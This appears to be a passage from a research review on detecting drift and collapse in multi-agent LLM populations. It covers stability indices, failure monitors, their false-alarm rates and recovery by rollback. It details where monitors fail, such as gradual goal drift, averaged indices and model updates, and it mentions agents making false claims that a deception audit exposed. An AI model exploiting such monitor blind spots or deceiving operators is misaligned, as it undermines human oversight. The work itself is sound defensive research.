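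The researchers scored each indicator by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a failing colony as more at risk than a surviving one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect indicator gives 1.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but they rose similarly in healthy hives, so they were useless as predictors. The plain average did slightly better. However, with only ten hives, guessing would often score anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the table cannot show that any indicator is better than another.

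In the same study, Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that does slow down before it collapses, gradually increasing the death rate of its foraging bees. Statistically significant warning signals took about 1,600 days of data to appear, and one-year records showed no lasting signal however often the researchers sampled them. So even when a collapse has warning signals in theory, they may become detectable only after the colony has died.

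Other collapses give no warning even in theory. Boettiger and Hastings list three cases: a large outside shock, a chance fluctuation that crosses the threshold, and conditions that change too quickly for a trend to appear. All three have counterparts among agents. An accepted cheat can enter the record in a single step, a few agents can make the same mistake on the same day, and a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight.

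Ashwin and colleagues also consider a slow system that drives a faster one. The slow system may show clear warning signs before it tips, but once it starts to tip, it can make the fast one tip almost immediately. The fast system may therefore show warning signs only after the slow one has started to tip. If a shared archive deteriorated over months and then failed within a day, agents that relied on it might go from normal work to confusion in hours. An operator watching only the agents would see nothing unusual until the archive failed.

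### Using one snapshot of many agents

A population has many members, so it might be possible to replace a long record of one agent with a single snapshot of all of them. The simplest version measures how much some quantity varies across the network. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, shows why this often fails. The expected variance is the sum of two parts:

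variance across members = lasting differences + temporary fluctuations

The spread between agents at any moment reflects both lasting differences and temporary fluctuations. A coordinator and a copy editor, for example, may differ on almost any measure for reasons unrelated to a collapse. Only the fluctuations grow without limit near some kinds of tipping point, and the lasting differences can shrink at the same time, which hides the increase in the overall spread.

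*Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) therefore compares each member with its own early baseline before calculating the variance. Suppose three agents had error rates of 2%, 5% and 11% at the start. If the rates are now 3%, 6% and 12%, every rate has risen by one percentage point and the variance of the changes is zero. If they are 1%, 9% and 12%, the changes are −1, +4 and +1, and the variance rises.

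Across 40 networks and four kinds of simulated system, this measure rose much more reliably than the ordinary variance as the system approached its tipping point. It still worked well when the researchers left out up to 80% of the members. That would be useful in a large population where an operator can inspect only some of the agents.

In the example's first case, every agent got worse by the same amount, and the measure did not change. Masuda's theory confirms that variance across members misses fluctuations they all share. Agents that run on the same model and read the same chat may well deteriorate together, so an operator would need to track the average as well. Neither paper tested language-model agents.

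### What data would an agent population need?

A useful measure would reflect the function at risk and be able to recover, such as the share of entries in a shared record that match the true stock or account balance. The number of surviving agents is a poor measure because it rarely changes and may never rise. The operator would also need some idea of what is slowly changing, such as the share of the archive that agents wrote from earlier summaries.

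By the standard error formula, detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.95 at two standard errors requires about 460 measurements before the change and another 460 after it. With hourly measurements during the AI Village's eight-hour day, that would take about 115 working days, or more than five months. Measuring every ten minutes would not help much, because successive measurements would be nearly the same. Conditions would also have to stay fairly constant within each of the two periods, but the Village usually changes its goal every week.

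Researchers can copy agents, which is a large advantage over studying lakes or bees. They could save a population every week, start 20 copies from each saved state, plant the same harmless error in each copy's shared record and measure how long the agents take to correct it. If the typical time rose from two hours to three and then to six, that would be direct evidence of slower recovery, and researchers wouldn't need months of undisturbed data to get it. Using copies would also keep the original agents from learning to expect the test.

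Researchers could then check whether slower recovery predicts collapse. With 20 populations that later collapsed and 20 that did not, all from the same setup, guessing would rarely produce an AUC above about 0.7, so a good indicator would be distinguishable from chance. The CIVA project completed 312 short runs, which suggests that experiments of this size are feasible for small towns. There is far less published evidence for worlds that run for weeks, such as Emergence World.

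## What should be monitored, and how well would it work?

An operator who can't keep testing copies of a population has to rely mostly on its ordinary logs. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures of a multi-agent system's behaviour. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
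| Response consistency (*C*) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use (*T*) | 0.25 | Which tools agents choose, in what order and with what settings |
| Coordination (*I*) | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, how far agents keep to their specialities |
| Behavioural boundaries (*B*) | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, how often a human has to step in |

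The index is the weighted sum of the four group averages:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The program then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm if the index is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

Averaging the 12 measures into one index can hide a serious failure. An alarm requires an index below 0.75. If humans start overriding every decision, the measure of human overrides drops from 1 to 0, but the index falls only to 0.93 if the other 11 measures stay at 1. With the rest still at 1, the index would fall to 0.80 if all three boundary measures dropped to 0, and to exactly 0.75 if coordination broke down completely. None of these failures would trigger an alarm. Separate alarms for each measure would catch them but would also produce more false alarms.

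The index also measures change rather than quality, so a system that has made the same mistake since its first day can get a perfect score, and switching to a better method lowers a system's score.

### What did Rath measure?

Two of Rath's figures are repeated especially often: detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and a 42% fall in task success. Both come from a simulation of 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, which was based on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulation's settings also determined which answers counted as correct.

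As far as the paper shows, Rath did not measure drift in any deployed agent. Rath writes in the limitations section that "our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes no data from real companies, and the 18 months are simulated time. The paper's figures, including the claimed 81.5% reduction in drift from combining three remedies, therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions.

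The figures would be hard to interpret even if the data were real. The median of 73 interactions is when the index fell below 0.85, not the alarm level of 0.75. The first 50-interaction window that excludes the baseline ends at interaction 70, so the median may partly reflect how soon the index can detect a change.

The 42% is the relative difference between high-scoring systems, at 87.3%, and low-scoring systems, at 50.6%. Rath also reports that low-scoring systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but this is partly circular because interventions lower the score.

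In simulation, having agents regularly summarise their history supposedly cuts drift by 51.9%. In the real AppWorld case, a rewrite of this kind destroyed most of an agent's lessons. Rath's list of measures is a reasonable starting point for deciding what to log, but its weights, thresholds and projected benefits need testing on real agents.

### Which signals are worth collecting?

A practical set of signals would cover individual agents, the group and the environment they share.

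| Level | Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Repeated probe questions | Changes in stated beliefs, rules or character | Agents that answer well but act badly | A few model calls per check |
| Agent | Internal activations | Movement away from a known character | False beliefs held in the normal character | Little computation, but needs access to the model's internals |
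| Group | Diversity of outputs | Agents becoming more alike | Whether their shared answer is right | Regular common questions and embeddings |
| Group | Copying between agents | Claims or methods that spread | The same mistake made independently | Logs of what each agent has read |
| Environment | Resources | Shortages and unpaid costs | Fraud or bad work in a well-supplied group | Very little |
| Environment | Unresolved errors | A backlog growing faster than agents repair it | Errors nobody has noticed | Staff or software to track errors |
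| Environment | Verified records | False claims about money, stock or finished work | Claims that no record covers | Building the records, after which checks are cheap |

Probe questions are best put to a temporary copy of the agent. The distance measure that Luo and Laban use can detect that an answer has changed, but the operator also needs questions with known answers and small tasks that require the agent to act. If the agent is meant to be a plain assistant, the Assistant Axis is one direction to track in its activations.

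If ten agents all report the same bank balance, their answers have no diversity, whether the balance is right or wrong. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) therefore treats low entropy as a sign of collapse only when unsupported claims are also common.

An operator can measure copying by comparing agents that have read a claim with agents that haven't. If 40% of the first group repeat the claim and only 5% of the second do, it is probably spreading. But agents that read the same messages may also share the same tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

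*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) measures influence more generally, as how much a message reduces uncertainty about the next one when the message before it is already known. The measure fell by 87% to 92% when messages were replaced with others from the same conversation, so it does respond to the actual exchange. But only eight of the paper's conversations were between language models, and it did not test how often the measure would raise false alarms or how long it would take to detect a problem.

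The environment is probably the best place to start monitoring. A simple record of energy levels would have shown that the GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World were failing to recharge. A backlog of errors is also easy to interpret. If agents add 12 errors a day to a shared record and fix 9, the backlog grows by 90 in 30 days. If new errors also become more frequent as the backlog grows, existing errors may be causing new ones.

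Verified records can expose convincing falsehoods, as the deception audit in Emergence World did with claims about credits. However, someone has to keep these records and see enough of the population to check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in open environments no platform mediates between participants, so by default nobody can do this.

### How well do detectors work on real runs?

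Researchers have tested several detectors on logs of real agents doing fairly short tasks. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on runs labelled as successes or failures to estimate the risk of failure after each step of a new run. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to flag warning signs in coding agents' runs.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor only on healthy runs, so it needed no examples of failure. The monitor predicts features of the agent's next step, such as its wording and tool use, and measures how far off the prediction was. It then keeps a running total:

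*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* − *κ*)

Here *zₜ* measures how surprising step *t* was and *κ* is an allowance for normal variation. If the allowance is 0.5 and every step scores 0.8, the total rises by 0.3 a step and passes an alarm level of 3 on the eleventh step, although no single step looks unusual. A lower alarm level would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

Dubey also wrote fixed checks that don't learn anything. One recalculates the agent's final total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required.

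| Detector | Failed runs caught | False alarms on successful runs | When it raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 56–93%, depending on the benchmark | Set to about 10% | Step 13 of 20 in one example |
| *Strained Coherence* | 15 of 28 (54%) | 1 of 16 (6%) | Median of 9 steps before the end |
| Dubey, trained monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) | One step after a planted fault in example runs |
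| Dubey, fixed checks | 60%, or 96% including the check for missing calls | 0 of 63 | At the final answer |

These results are encouraging for catching failed tasks, but none of the tests followed a population for weeks. The warnings also come late. In *Strained Coherence*, the first flag in a failed run typically came 84% of the way through. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small share of turns are highly relevant to the eventual failure and that these tend to come late, which may explain the delay.

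Dubey's monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five sets of real runs, but no monitor of this type caught gradual ones. If an agent changes only a little at each step, each step is still easy to predict from the last.

A monitor may also fail when the underlying model changes. Dubey calibrated a monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B doing the same tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated healthy from unhealthy runs no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUC rose to 0.89. A model update could therefore make a monitor useless until the operator recalibrates it on healthy runs from the new model.

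Using a language model as a judge avoids some of this work but isn't reliable either. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures in Dubey's runs, with false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases where the agent received corrupted information. Dubey's trained monitor caught all the corrupted-information cases in the same runs, so the two could work well together. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a test of five judges and five prompting strategies, in which no combination had an AUC above 0.65 for detecting runs that falsely appeared successful.

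*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring persona drift in everyday use. Its detector had an AUC of 0.83 on real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, compared with 0.92 on artificial prompts. But the detector scores the user's prompts by their similarity to descriptions of good and bad habits. It doesn't examine the agent's actions, so it can't show directly whether the agent has drifted.

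### Steady answers can be wrong

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether measures that don't require the right answer can warn of falling accuracy. Three models had 100-turn conversations in which they tracked things such as a budget or warehouse stock. With the whole conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions didn't get harder.

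GPT-4o mini's answers became more alike as they became less accurate. The similarity score for repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, probably because the model kept reasoning from the same wrong version of the facts. Detectors that used the measures other than accuracy caught at most 11% of planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

This is a problem for the Agent Stability Index, which weights consistency most heavily. Şenol compared repeated answers at the same turn, whereas Rath compares answers over time, so the measures aren't identical. But most of the fall in accuracy happened within 20 turns, so Rath's 20-interaction baseline would have included much of it as normal behaviour.

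When ordinary software replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current facts, accuracy stayed between 65% and 71% after turn 20. The models tested were older and mostly small, and a summary written by the agent would probably help less. Still, the result suggests that verified records help prevent errors as well as detect them.

Şenol also calculated how small a fall in accuracy a monitor could detect, even if it knew which answers were right. If it averages *W* turns from each of *m* conversations, the fall *δ* must be at least

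*δ* = (*z*₁₋α *σ*₀ + *z*ᵦ *σ*₁) / √(*mW*)

Here *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the spreads of individual results before and after the fall, and the *z* values come from the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. If accuracy starts at 80% and the monitor uses a 20-turn window, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, then with one conversation the monitor can detect a fall of about 24 percentage points. With six conversations it can detect a fall of 10 points, and with 18 a fall of 5. A monitor that checks at every turn needs a stricter threshold, so it can detect only larger falls.

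An operator can pool results from many agents in this way, but the formula is valid only if their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they share a model and a chat. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *m* agents provide only as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 18 agents provide about as much information as four independent ones, and the smallest detectable fall rises from 5 points to about 12.

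### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a good detector can give mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 1% of weeks precede a collapse, and a detector raises an alarm in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of all others. Out of 1,000 weeks, it would flag 9 of the 10 that precede a collapse and about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of weeks that precede a collapse, *s* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

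P(collapse coming | alarm) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 54% | 17% | 3% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few collapses. The bottom row treats the per-task rates for Dubey's trained monitor as weekly rates. In practice, the weekly false alarm rate could be much higher. A population that completes 100 tasks a week, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, would have at least one in 99.4% of weeks.

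A second test can help a lot. If an alarm is 15% likely to be right and an independent detector with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate agrees, the probability rises to about 77%. Two language models reading the same misleading log aren't independent, so checking against a bank balance would be a better second test than using another language model.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still worth investigating if that takes an hour of testing and a collapse would destroy a month of work. But such an alarm would be a poor reason to erase every agent's memory. The 1% figure is only an example, because nobody knows how often deployed populations collapse.

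### How to test a monitor

A monitor needs testing on many complete runs, including healthy ones. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence. Şenol gives this limit as 78% for two runs and 22% for 12. It takes 59 clean runs to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. By the same formula, Dubey's result of 0 false alarms in 63 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%.

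Examples of collapse are harder to collect. If a detector catches 18 of 20 collapses, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Even 20 examples would take about 38 years to collect from a single population if one week in 100 precedes a collapse. Researchers will therefore have to run many populations in parallel, choose conditions under which collapse is more common, or introduce disturbances deliberately.

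When researchers plant a disturbance, they know exactly when the trouble began. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) added adversarial agents to simulated societies at round 10 or 20 and compared behaviour in the five rounds before and after. Akkil and colleagues designed Emergence World so that researchers can introduce phishing attacks, sudden shortages or a rogue agent.

Planted errors may be too easy to find, however. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) tested how well language models could find outdated statements in the rules given to coding agents. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of planted errors on average, but only 50% of the real ones. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12 of the 47 real errors. Researchers should therefore report results for planted and natural failures separately.

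Testing a fresh copy of an agent, without its accumulated state, helps identify the cause of a change that a monitor has detected. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how an unannounced model update, a change in users' requests and an overfull context can all look like a change in the model. To tell these apart, an operator could give the fresh copy both the current work and some tasks saved from the first week. If the copy does worse on the saved tasks than the agent originally did, the model or its tools have probably changed. If it matches the original results on those tasks but does badly on the current work, the work may have become harder. If it does well on both and the old agent does badly, the old agent's accumulated state is the likely cause.

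Finally, researchers should fix the monitor's rules and thresholds before trying them on held-out runs. These should be whole runs, because two weeks from the same run share memories, agents and past mistakes. When Dubey applied the checks unchanged to 120 later runs, the detection rate without the check for missing calls fell from 60% to 54%, again with no false alarms. One of Şenol's rules, developed on GPT-4o mini, did much worse than Dubey's checks. With Llama 3 70B, it raised an alarm in 11 of 18 conversations where the difficulty changed and 6 of 12 where it didn't.

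### What should happen after an alarm?

A pause is a sensible first response because the operator can usually reverse it. It stops the agents from spreading an error while the operator tests fresh copies. In Dubey's experiments, an automatic stop ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved time but didn't fix the underlying fault. A business can't pause everything, since suppliers still deliver and bills still fall due.

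Blocking individual actions can also do harm. In tests reported in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), having a safety model review each action before it took effect made GPT-5.4 markedly less successful at long engineering tasks.

Taking an agent back a few steps and telling it what went wrong works fairly well for a single failed task. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. A simple retry fixed 16% of them, and a retry with a message naming the failed check fixed 45%. Giving the agent more detail, sometimes including the right answer, did no better (36%). Wang's more general warnings about drift significantly improved only one of four behaviours, resistance to fabrication.

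Restoring an earlier state has the best evidence, provided the restoration is complete. Zhuang and colleagues let agents restore both their context and their files from a checkpoint, while keeping a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring the context but not the files lowered it to 43.9%, well below the rate with no restoration. Similarly, clearing an agent's memory but leaving its faulty work in a shared folder could be worse than doing nothing.

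In a test on 50 runs that were already stuck, restoration rescued 30%, compared with 8% when the agents continued without it. These agents had an unusual advantage, because a checker showed them which requirement they had failed. The system also couldn't undo anything outside the agent's own files, such as an email.

Restoring a saved copy of an agent's memory works much better than telling the agent to ignore what it has learned since a certain point. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on questions about long conversations. A Llama 3.1 8B agent scored 36.1 out of 100 after restoration and 2.3 with instructions alone. But when the system had to find the right saved version from a description, it chose correctly only 20.5% of the time.

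The last version saved before the alarm may already contain the problem, since slow drift can begin long before anyone detects it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) adds that a technically sound snapshot can still contain a document that failed its checks or an outdated plan. The operator should therefore test saved versions from newest to oldest until one behaves normally. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback must also cover summaries and anything else derived from the bad memory.

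Replacing an agent is more drastic, and the closest evidence is mixed. Zhuang and colleagues tested a strategy that returned the files to their starting state and began again with lessons from earlier attempts. On their own tasks, this worked better than continuing, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks, 70.8% of restarted runs succeeded compared with 78.7% of continued ones. In a population, a replacement would also need a reliable record of its predecessor's promises. If the other agents had caused the problem, as in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments, the replacement might soon behave the same way.

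All of these recovery experiments involved single agents. Ding and colleagues found no study in their survey that reported how often recovery succeeds after an agent's memory becomes corrupted, how much information is lost, or what resources recovery requires. Researchers could test recovery in populations by making several copies of a drifting population, leaving one alone to see whether it recovers unaided, and trying a different response on each of the others.
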